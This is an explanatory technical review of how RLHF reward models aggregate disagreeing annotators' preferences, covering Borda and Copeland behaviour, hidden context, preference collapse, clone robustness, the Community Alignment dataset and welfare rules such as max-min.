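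The result also depends on how often annotators compare each pair, which developers may regard as a technical detail. If annotators compare x with y more than one and a half times as often as they compare either with z, the fitted model ranks x first, because comparisons between x and y make up a larger share of the loss.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain under the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences. If some of the people who favour x claimed to prefer z to y, y's score would fall. If just over a tenth of all annotators, or about a sixth of x's supporters, did this, x would win. An individual crowdworker judges only a few pairs and is unlikely to change the result, but an organised group might.

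### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between annotators as part of a wider problem they call hidden context, which is any information that affects a judgment but is not available to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, and the instructions the annotator received.

Their example is a chatbot for university applicants, whose developer asks customers whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and find the information a minor nuisance, losing 1 unit of utility each. The other 20% gain 20 units each, because the information tells them how they could afford to study. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor not mentioning them, so the trained chatbot mentions them less.

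Borda ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another, because each person adds to a response's score only the share of alternatives they like less. Someone's favourite response gets the same score from them however much they need it. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme preferences, but it also hides serious needs.

The loss of information is harmless under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. This might describe careless mistakes, but not groups with different values. They also prove that the two orders can differ even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. In the condolence example, if x's supporters feel much more strongly than everyone else, x has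 both majority support and the highest average utility, but training still ranks y first.

To detect hidden context, the researchers trained reward models that give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that the score depends on who judges the response or which instruction they follow. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include which instruction applied to each pair.

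Differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in one model's scores on the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, so the method had detected the conflict without any label for it. The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. One of the new models did so for 13.4% when the researchers ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions, and its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's.

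This experiment used two sets of instructions, not groups with different values. Ranking answers by their worst plausible score is attractive when low scores reflect danger, but when they reflect sincere disagreement, it would give a small group a near-veto over any answer it disliked.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. The vote turns every P(a over b) into 1 or 0, so a response's total support becomes the number of contests it wins. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by that number.

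In the condolence example, x wins two contests, y wins one and z wins none, so x comes first. The Copeland rule always selects a Condorcet winner if there is one. It does this by counting x's 60 to 40 win over y the same as y's 90 to 10 win over z. Two developers with identical annotators could therefore train models that prefer different responses only because one developer cleaned the labels first.

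When labels split 60 to 40, the loss penalises a model that is too confident, which limits the gap between the two scores. Replacing the split with a single majority label also removes this limit, provided the labels contain no cycles. A larger gap then always lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing until a penalty or the end of training stops them.

Many datasets have only one annotator per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 theorem by Xiao and colleagues that, in this case, standard training respects majorities and picks Condorcet winners. But the majority for each pair is then a single annotator, who may not agree with the population. If a different random annotator judged each of the three pairs in the condolence example, x and y would each have a 36% chance of winning both their contests, and z would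 have a 4% chance. The remaining 24% of the time, the labels would form a cycle. Across many similar prompts, the labels would average out to the population's shares, and a model that pooled those prompts would move back towards Borda.

### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

In the condolence example, the reward model scores y only 0.145 higher than x, but training the language model against these scores can magnify that lead. The table shows how often the trained model gives each response under Rafailov and colleagues' formula, if all three are equally likely before training.

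| | x (secular) | y (mixed) | z (religious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' first choices | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model with β = 1 | 40% | 46% | 14% |
| Model with β = 0.1 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| Model with β = 0.02 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, even a 51 to 49 split in preferences leads the optimal model to give the majority's response every time. They call this extreme case preference collapse. A perfect reward model doesn't prevent it, because training aims to maximize reward, not to reproduce the split.

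The penalty causes a different bias by pulling the result towards what the starting model did. Suppose annotators compare only x and y, 60% prefer x, and the starting model gives y 90% of the time. With β at 1, the trained model gives x only 14% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives x 87% of the time. A β of about 0.16 would make it give x 60% of the time, but a prompt with a different split or starting point would need a different value.

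Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a reward for varied answers, measured by entropy. The optimal model then gives each response with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward model's score, regardless of the starting model. Rewarding variety across all possible strings of text would also encourage gibberish, so the practical version covers only responses that resemble natural language. In tests, it reduced the divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model.

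That measure compares the language model with the reward model, not with people. In the condolence example, a perfect match would give the β = 1 row, where y is ahead of x. The method can stop optimisation from exaggerating the reward model's preferences, but it keeps any error in how the reward model combined the annotators' choices.

### Real reward models can depart from Borda

The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one response's score changes others too. This lets the model score new responses, but it also limits the rankings it can produce.

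Suppose the only feature is how religious a response is, with x at 0, y at 1 and z at 2, and the score is a fixed multiple of that number. The model can rank them x, y, z or z, y, x, but it can never put y first. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) use the same arrangement to show that such a model can produce only two of the six possible orders. When fitted to the condolence data, this model puts x first. x is the Condorcet winner, but the model picks it only because it cannot put y, the Borda winner, first.

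Richer features remove such limits, but they do not resolve real conflicts between annotators. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as alike, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit, such as majority cycles, and it can grow as the model distinguishes more responses. In their experiments, total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Extra detail still does not worsen the best possible fit, because a richer model can produce every score that a simpler one could.

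### A ranking that everyone rejects

With unrestricted scores, Borda never ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. Restricting the scores can break this guarantee. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that, for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses, the best-fitting linear model can reverse a unanimous preference. This can happen even when the developer has every annotator's complete ranking and a linear model could represent each person's preferences exactly.

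For example, suppose a linear model scores condolence messages on religious content and practical help. Sixty percent of the annotators want less religious content and more practical help, and weigh the two equally. The other 40% want more religious content and are indifferent to practical help. Nearly all the training data consist of the first two kinds of comparison in the table, in equal numbers.

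| How the second message differs from the first | The 60% prefer | The 40% prefer | Learned change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit more religious | First | Second | −0.41 |
| 1 unit less religious, 1 unit more practical | Second | First | +0.41 |
| 1 unit more religious, 2 units more practical | Second | Second | −0.41 |

In the first row, 40% prefer the more religious message, so a unit of religion changes the score by ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. In the second row, 60% prefer the less religious message, so its score must be 0.41 higher. Removing a unit of religion already accounts for that difference. Practical help therefore gets a weight of zero, because the extra help changed nobody's choice in these comparisons. The model then gives the second message in the last row a lower score than the first, even though every annotator prefers the second.

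On a graph with religion on one axis and practical help on the other, the disputed comparisons in the first two rows are arrows pointing in different directions. The model has to fit both with a single direction of improvement. That direction points straight towards less religion, but the arrow for the unanimous comparison points partly towards more religion.

The model ranks the pair incorrectly only while comparisons like the last row make up less than about 0.7% of the data. In Ge and colleagues' proof, the two responses in the unanimous pair have almost the same features, so reversing their order adds almost nothing to the loss.

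Ge and colleagues prove that training on the majority label for each pair makes a linear model follow the majority on every pair whenever some linear model can. But no rule that uses only these labels can guarantee respect for unanimous preferences. Sometimes a linear model has to overrule at least one majority, and the labels don't show which majorities were 51% and which were 100%, so the model may overrule a unanimous one.

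Their repair uses only the linear models that rank every unanimous pair correctly. Of the responses these models can rank first, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. This rule respects unanimity and, where possible, every majority. It requires a separate calculation for each response at each position, and it can fail to produce a ranking if people's preferences do not fit the linear model.

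### What does it cost to enforce agreement?

Making the reward model more flexible is not enough on its own to prevent this failure. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to reward models that use polynomials of any fixed degree, and to simple neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. Three annotators and two features are enough to produce the failure, although more flexible models need more responses. The construction uses 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but have not proved, that deeper networks and transformers, the design behind current language models, have the same problem.

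They also show that better-balanced data can help. Each comparison has a direction (the mix of features by which the two responses differ) and a length (the size of the difference). If comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the best linear model respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the dataset, as long as at least two annotators have different preferences. Even coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary. In the last table, the data covered only two directions well, and neither showed how much practical help was worth relative to religion.

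A developer can rescale the differences to equal lengths without collecting new data. Covering every direction is harder, because a language model's internal representation of a text can have hundreds or thousands of features. Even perfectly balanced data do not guarantee that the model follows majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the model should do so, because the ranking could then change abruptly when a group grew from 49% to 51%.

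Nasipuri and colleagues instead leave the data unchanged and measure how much a linear model's scores must change to satisfy both conditions. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's score. They then use a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the smallest total slack that puts every unanimous and majority pair in the right order by at least a chosen margin. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops some majority pairs but keeps every unanimous one.

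For m responses and a margin η, the total slack is at most about η × m²/4, and some datasets require at least half of that. But slack is specific to particular responses, so a developer can't apply it to new text and can deploy only the linear part. A second program therefore adds a penalty for every pair that the linear part fails to order correctly without slack. This makes the linear part more accurate but requires more slack.

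The researchers tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a public issue. They sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | none |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 0.0021 |
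| Slack plus penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 0.0025 |

With the margin they used, the theoretical maximum for the smallest-slack program was 10, so the real preferences were far easier to fit than the worst case. Both programs ran faster than the Bradley–Terry fit. The 2.24% in the first row is evidence that reversals of unanimous preferences occur outside constructed examples, though each "unanimous" group had only five people.

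The comparison is weaker evidence about new responses, because the researchers counted errors on the same rankings they had used to fit the models. With 768 features and at most six pairs per question, a model can easily fit those rankings closely. The researchers also tested linear models on fixed features, whereas developers often train the whole network.

Developers should also treat the two conditions differently. Hardly anyone would defend a model that reverses a unanimous preference, but unanimity is rare in a large group, so enforcing it settles few disputes. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that it matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. Enforcing majority choices settles many more disputes, but always in the majority's favour. In the condolence example, it would require the secular response x to rank above the mixed response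 y. A developer who values Borda's tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers should therefore enforce only unanimity.

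## How do the answers on offer limit the views that can be learned?

Any rule for combining annotators' choices can rank only the responses the annotators saw. A developer can recruit a representative pool of annotators, weight it carefully and still lose a view if none of those responses expresses it.

If annotators for the condolence chatbot see only the secular response x and the religious response z, the 30% who would have chosen the mixed response y choose z instead. The dataset then records 40% support for the religious response, although only 10% of annotators like it best.

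Now suppose the model writes only secular responses, some longer or warmer than others. Annotators will choose by length and warmth, and the dataset will contain no sign that 40% of them wanted faith mentioned. Hiring more annotators would not help in either case.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the answers people want with the answers models write. They also tested a way to make candidate responses more varied and used it to build a preference dataset called Community Alignment.

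### What people chose and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and also by race in the United States. Each person read 20 of 60 prompts and chose the best of four responses to each. The prompts were everyday requests, such as asking for help with stage fright or gift ideas for a five-year-old niece.

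For 70% of the prompts, the responses varied along one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- Traditional against secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values stress reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
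- Survival against self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress tolerance, equality, the environment and a say in political decisions.

The remaining prompts were about gender roles or the balance between the individual and the group. The researchers concentrated on the first two dimensions because an exploratory study of about 200 people per country had suggested that preferences varied most along them.

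Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote all the responses. One was its default answer. For the others, the researchers asked it for different perspectives on a dimension, then hand-picked one response for each end and one balanced response. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, the balanced one 0.5, and the traditional or survival one 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average over their choices, excluding any default answers.

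Scores varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. Zhang and colleagues suggest the countries were similar because the prompts were so ordinary. The World Values Survey questions behind the two dimensions ask about God, abortion and national pride, on which countries differ more.

Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts in their own words. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

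Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

Americans picked the default answer 61% of the time, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would give 25%, so the previous result does not mean that most people dislike what models write. Counting these choices moves people's scores towards self-expression, though a substantial group in each country stays on the survival side.

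The scoring also makes people look more varied than they are. Without the default answers, a typical American's score on each dimension is based on about three choices, so someone who ignored values could easily get an extreme score by chance. The models' scores, by contrast, average over all the prompts. The judge also compared each answer only with the balanced one, so an answer that was slightly more secular counted as fully secular.

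The exact figure of 41% therefore deserves little weight. The direction of the models' lean is better supported, because the judge agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 84% of the time on the first dimension and 88% to 91% on the second. The models tested, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

### Why do independent samples miss some values?

Developers usually produce candidate responses by running the same prompt several times independently. A setting called temperature controls how random each word choice is. When GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times this way, every answer began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

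Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four responses contained at least one that expressed a given value. Averaged across models, 15% of sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values.

A short calculation shows how little such sets can teach a reward model. If every response has the same independent chance p of being traditional, a set of four contains at least one with probability

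1 − (1 − p)⁴

A result of 15% implies that p is about 4%. About 8% of randomly drawn pairs would then contain one traditional response and one of another kind, and only those pairs show which kind an annotator prefers. The developer would need 23 responses to each prompt to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. In practice p varies between prompts, and where it is zero, no number of samples will produce a traditional response.

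Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably broaden the range of values in the answers, because it varies the wording more than the values. Sampling from many models has a similar weakness if the models all favor the same values.

The researchers' alternative, which they call negatively correlated sampling, is to ask one model for all four responses at once, with an instruction that they should "represent diverse values". The model writes each response with the earlier ones in its context, so it is less likely to repeat an outlook it has already expressed. This raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

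When given the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now offered company in one answer, suggested talking through the task in another, recommended starting with five minutes' work in a third, and treated a slow conversation as worthwhile in itself in a fourth.

The method still misses traditional responses in 40% of sets and survival responses in 47%. Which values count as diverse also depends on the model, so the method cannot supply an outlook the model has not learned, and it may produce a caricature of one the model has learned badly. If the religious condolence message reads like a parody, religious annotators may choose the secular one, and the dataset will record a preference they do not hold.

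### Does training on more varied answers work?

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models could learn each of the four values from different sets of candidate responses. They paired opening prompts from PRISM, which they considered the most diverse public preference dataset available, with three sets of responses. Llama 3.3 generated one set with independent sampling and another with negatively correlated sampling. The third set contained PRISM's original responses from 21 models.

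A version of the GPT-4o judge then simulated an annotator with one consistent preference, for example by choosing the response to each prompt that best expressed traditional values. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and the same judge compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training had no overall effect on how strongly the answers expressed the preferred values. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

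| Value the judge favoured | Independent samples, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The varied responses helped even with secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favoured. An annotator's preference is clear when they choose between a secular and a religious response, but very little of it shows when all four responses are secular.

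The researchers repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter model and three other methods: putting examples of preferred answers in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning alone, and a form of reinforcement learning. Negatively correlated sampling gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The reinforcement learning results are less comparable than the rest because the researchers often had to use a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model when training on the less varied responses. Otherwise, the trained model produced useless answers.

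The experiment tests only whether a known preference survives training, so using the same judge to label the data and score the results is a less serious flaw than it would be in a study of what people like. On a sample of 120 pairs, this judge agreed with human labels 86% of the time on the first dimension and 78% on the second. Since the preference was the same in every column, the differences must come mostly from the candidate responses. If an annotator who always wants the traditional answer barely affects the trained model, a real person with less consistent preferences is unlikely to affect it.

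The researchers acknowledge that the evidence that the remedy works is weaker. They tested two broad dimensions, and an instruction to vary values may help less with differences in humour, tact or politics that these dimensions do not capture. The experiment also used the judge's choices instead of those made by PRISM's annotators, so it does not show how much of the annotators' preferences a model could learn.

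### The Community Alignment dataset

The released dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, more than eight times the number the researchers count in PRISM. In each comparison, an annotator chose one of four responses. All four came from negatively correlated sampling, except in the first turn of a conversation, when one was Llama's default answer.

About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's written explanation of the choice. The typical annotator completed 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so individuals are easier to study.

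At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same responses. However, the researchers prepared these prompts in advance with Llama's help, and their instructions ruled out politics, human rights, and mental or emotional health. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the responses to those.

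Recruitment also left the usual gaps. The researchers wanted annotators who resembled each country's generative AI users. In India, 69% of annotators were men and only 4% were 55 or over. Older annotators often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone had to know some English because the instructions and written explanations were in English. More than three quarters of the American annotators had completed post-secondary education. The researchers therefore identified a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it by education.

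More real choices and more varied responses did not guarantee a better match to a country's values. Agarwal and colleagues compared PLURAL with Community Alignment, using only data from Indian annotators on prompts those annotators had written. This gave them 53,988 training examples, about three times as many as PLURAL had for India, yet Indian evaluators more often judged the PLURAL model's answers typical of their country. This may be because preferences about everyday answers differ more within countries than between them, as the YouGov survey found.

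### When one view appears many times

Varying the responses reveals missing preferences and also changes how common each view is among the candidates. This can change the winner under the Borda rule, which standard training approximates.

In the condolence example, suppose the developer replaces the religious response z with a near-copy of the mixed response y, such as the same message with two sentences swapped. Annotators split evenly between y and its copy, and the 60% who prefer x to y also prefer x to the copy. The table shows the Borda scores for this case and two others.

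| Candidate responses | x | y and each copy | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | y |
| x, y, one copy of y | 1.2 | 0.9 | none | x |
| x, y, z, one copy of y | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | x and y tie |
| x, y, z, two copies of y | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | x |

The winner changes from y to x in the second row, although nobody's opinion of x or y has changed. Removing z alone would have caused this change, but z remains in the last two rows, and adding enough copies of y still makes x win.

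Repeating a view can therefore harm it. Each copy of y gives x another 60 to 40 win, while y only draws with its copy. In this example, copies of x also help x against y. The winner depends on z's share of the candidates. If responses like z make up more than a quarter of them, y comes first, and if they make up less, x does.

How the candidates are sampled could thus decide the result. A model that rarely writes religious messages would produce candidates that favour x. Asking the same model for diverse values might raise the religious share above a quarter and favour y. More varied candidates give a fuller picture of what people want, but they don't make a Borda vote more neutral.

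Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas and styles, so paraphrases of the same answer are common. How many of them reach the dataset depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, and may have little to do with anyone's preferences. Someone could also add paraphrases deliberately to change the outcome.

### Making training robust to near-copies

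Voting theorists have long asked that adding a duplicate of a candidate should not affect who wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this condition to reward models. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ above zero, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one has only these effects:

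- The score of every existing response changes by at most δ.
- The scores of the new response and the one it resembles differ by at most δ.

The definition assumes enough data to know how the population splits on every pair. If data are scarce, judgments of a near-copy can be useful evidence, and the scores should change.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training fails this test, even with exact copies. Their proof uses three groups:

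| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a | b | c |
| 30% | c | a | b |
| 30% | b | c | a |

The annotators sometimes choose the response they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model allows. Response a starts with the highest Borda score, 1.59 against 1.50 for b, counting half a point for each response's comparison with itself. Adding a copy of c puts b ahead, 2.14 to 2.04, because b wins 64% of its comparisons with c and a wins 45%.

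A developer can merge exact copies of a response, but merging near-copies is harder, because any cut-off would merge pairs just inside it and count pairs just outside it as separate. The researchers instead give each response a uniqueness weight, w, which is the chance that a point chosen at random from the space of all possible responses lies closer to that response than to any other candidate. Responses in a crowded area share that area's weight, so each gets less than an isolated response.

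The new loss multiplies the term for each pair by both responses' weights:

L = −Σ w(a) × w(b) × P(a over b) × log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + (λ/2) × Σ w(a) × r(a)²

The second sum is a small penalty on large scores, and λ sets its strength. The resulting reward model ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win over response b counts in proportion to w(b).

For example, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response's weight falls to 0.025 and the near-copy's is 0.395, but their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original 0.375. The uneven split does little harm because people judge the two almost identically.

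Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones, as long as each person's liking for a response changes only gradually with its position in the space. To illustrate it, they had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food, and simulate annotators whose tastes followed the pattern in the last table. Standard training gave romance the highest scores. When the researchers added restaurant descriptions, which largely repeated the food theme, art moved into first place. With uniqueness weights, adding these descriptions hardly changed the scores.

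The experiment used 1,000 simulated comparisons per dataset and descriptions written to fall into neat categories, so it shows that near-copies can change a result but not how often they do. The theory also requires many comparisons of every pair, but in real datasets a generated response often appears in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single candidate.

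### Which responses count as similar?

Grouping responses and weighting them by uniqueness both require a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can change which response wins. In the condolence example, suppose the secular response x is at 0 on a line and the religious response z is at 1. The table shows the results when the developer's measure puts the mixed response y at each of two points between them. The weighted scores again count a response's contest with itself as a draw.

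| Position of y | Weights of x, y and z | Weighted score of x | Weighted score of y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.60 | y |
| 0.6 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | x |

Within each row, the weights keep near-copies of an answer from changing the winner. With y at 0.4, adding ten more copies within 0.01 of it would leave z's weight at about 0.3 and y in first place. But someone has to judge whether a message of practical help that also mentions faith is closer to a secular message or a religious one, and here that judgment determines which answer wins.

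The weights also depend on the boundaries of the space. If the developer keeps y at 0.6 but extends the line to 1.5, to allow for messages more devout than z, z's weight rises to 0.47 and y wins again. Every part of the space counts equally toward the weights, including parts that contain answers nobody would want. Halpern and colleagues therefore say the guarantee holds only relative to a fixed geometry.

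Developers would probably measure similarity with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Procaccia and colleagues used one from OpenAI for the Paris descriptions. An embedding may not reflect the differences that matter to people. "I'm praying for you" and "I'm thinking of you" are similar in many respects, but a religious mourner and an atheist might each care a lot about which one they received. If the embedding places them close together, the method treats them as near-copies and gives them similar scores, which can erase a preference that annotators clearly expressed.

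The classical definition of clones uses ballots rather than embeddings. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Applying this definition requires complete rankings, which preference datasets rarely contain, and it can give surprising results. All three groups of annotators rank y and z next to each other, so the mixed and religious messages are clones. If the developer treats them as a single option that mentions faith, x beats it by 60 to 40. Yet 90% of annotators prefer y to z, and they could reasonably object to treating the two as the same answer.

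## Which other rules have been proposed, and whom does each favour?

The rankings in the condolence example do not show how much each message would help the people who receive it. Suppose a developer could measure that help as a utility, on a scale that allows comparisons between people:

| Share of annotators | x (secular) | y (mixed) | z (religious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
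| 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These utilities fit each group's ranking. The next table applies five rules to them, all of which researchers have suggested for training language models.

| Rule | What the model sends | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 30% | Utility for the 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | y | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Nash welfare | y | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
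| Max-min | z | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Maximal lottery | x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Random dictatorship | x 60%, y 30%, z 10% | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The weighted sum comes first in the last column because it picks whatever has the highest average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that alternatives such as max-min training and maximal lotteries make the aggregation rule more explicit than pooled training does, though not all of this work is settled practice.

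### Adding or multiplying utilities

Weighted utilitarian welfare gives each person or group g a weight and adds up the weighted utilities:

W(a) = Σ w(g) × u(g, a)

With weights equal to population shares, y scores 0.48 + 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.70. To train a model this way, a developer fits a separate reward model to each person or group, averages their scores, and trains the language model on the average. Standard training also puts y first here, but the two methods can differ because only the weighted sum takes into account how strongly people feel. If the 60% valued y at only 0.3 and z at 0.2, their ranking would not change, so Borda would still pick y, while the weighted sum would pick x by 0.60 to 0.40.

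*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies weighted sums with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that individual and collective preferences between gambles all satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, collective utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

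The theorem does not specify what the weights should be, and it excludes a common view of fairness. If two equal groups want different answers equally strongly, a weighted sum is the same whether the model always gives the first group's answer or gives each answer half the time. Anyone who thinks the second policy is fairer has to reject one of the axioms.

In practice, putting everyone's utilities on a common scale is the harder problem. If the message mattered ten times as much to the 10%, giving them utilities of 0, 1 and 4, then y and z would tie at 0.79. A developer who misjudges how much a bad answer hurts a small group can therefore choose the wrong winner even with perfect rankings.

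Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both responses have the same total utility, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so Nash welfare favours the even outcome. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash or max-min welfare into reward modelling to make results fairer between groups.

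A developer would normally maximise the logarithm of the product, which is a weighted sum of log utilities. Ding and colleagues' welfare function takes the same form when its inequality parameter is 0. The logarithm makes a small gain in utility count in inverse proportion to the utility a person already has. At y, an extra 0.01 for a member of the 10% counts eight times as much as an extra 0.01 for a member of the 60%.

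Multiplying utilities prevents anyone from gaining influence by using larger numbers. If the utilities of the 10% were ten times as large, the product would grow by the same factor for all three messages. But the result depends heavily on where zero is set. Response x scores 0, however much the majority likes it, because 40% of people have a utility of 0 for it. The result also depends on whether the developer counts people or groups. If each group's utility is raised to the power of its population share, y beats z by 0.62 to 0.43, but if each group contributes one factor, z beats y by 0.080 to 0.056. Adding 1 to every utility would make y win the second version too, without changing how anyone feels about the messages.

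### Putting the worst-off group first

The max-min rule selects the option that gives the worst-off group the highest utility. The lowest group utility is 0 with x, 0.1 with y and 0.4 with z, so the rule selects z.

The philosopher John Rawls made max-min famous as a principle of justice. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished it from the rule of the same name for choosing under uncertainty, calling them "two very different things". A developer can therefore adopt max-min on the grounds that the people a system serves worst have the strongest claim to improvement, without being pessimistic about who will use the system.

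Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the principle into a training method. They first sort annotators into groups with an algorithm that alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward model. They then train the language model to maximise

the lowest value, over all groups g, of: average score from g's reward model − β × distance from the starting model

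At each stage, training uses the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest average score.

To show why one reward model is not enough, the researchers simulated a majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted concise ones. A language model trained on the pooled preferences produced very positive text without regard to conciseness. The researchers also proved a lower bound on how far such a model falls short of one trained for a single group. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller or have more distinctive preferences. These results are a good argument against treating a pooled reward as everyone's reward. They do not show that max-min is the right compromise, because any single model will disappoint someone when two groups want incompatible things.

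Small groups also have little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes. Max-min training served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up roughly 20% of the annotators. Below that, the minority's reward model was too inaccurate. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a reward model fitted to a group that supplies 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one fitted to all of it.

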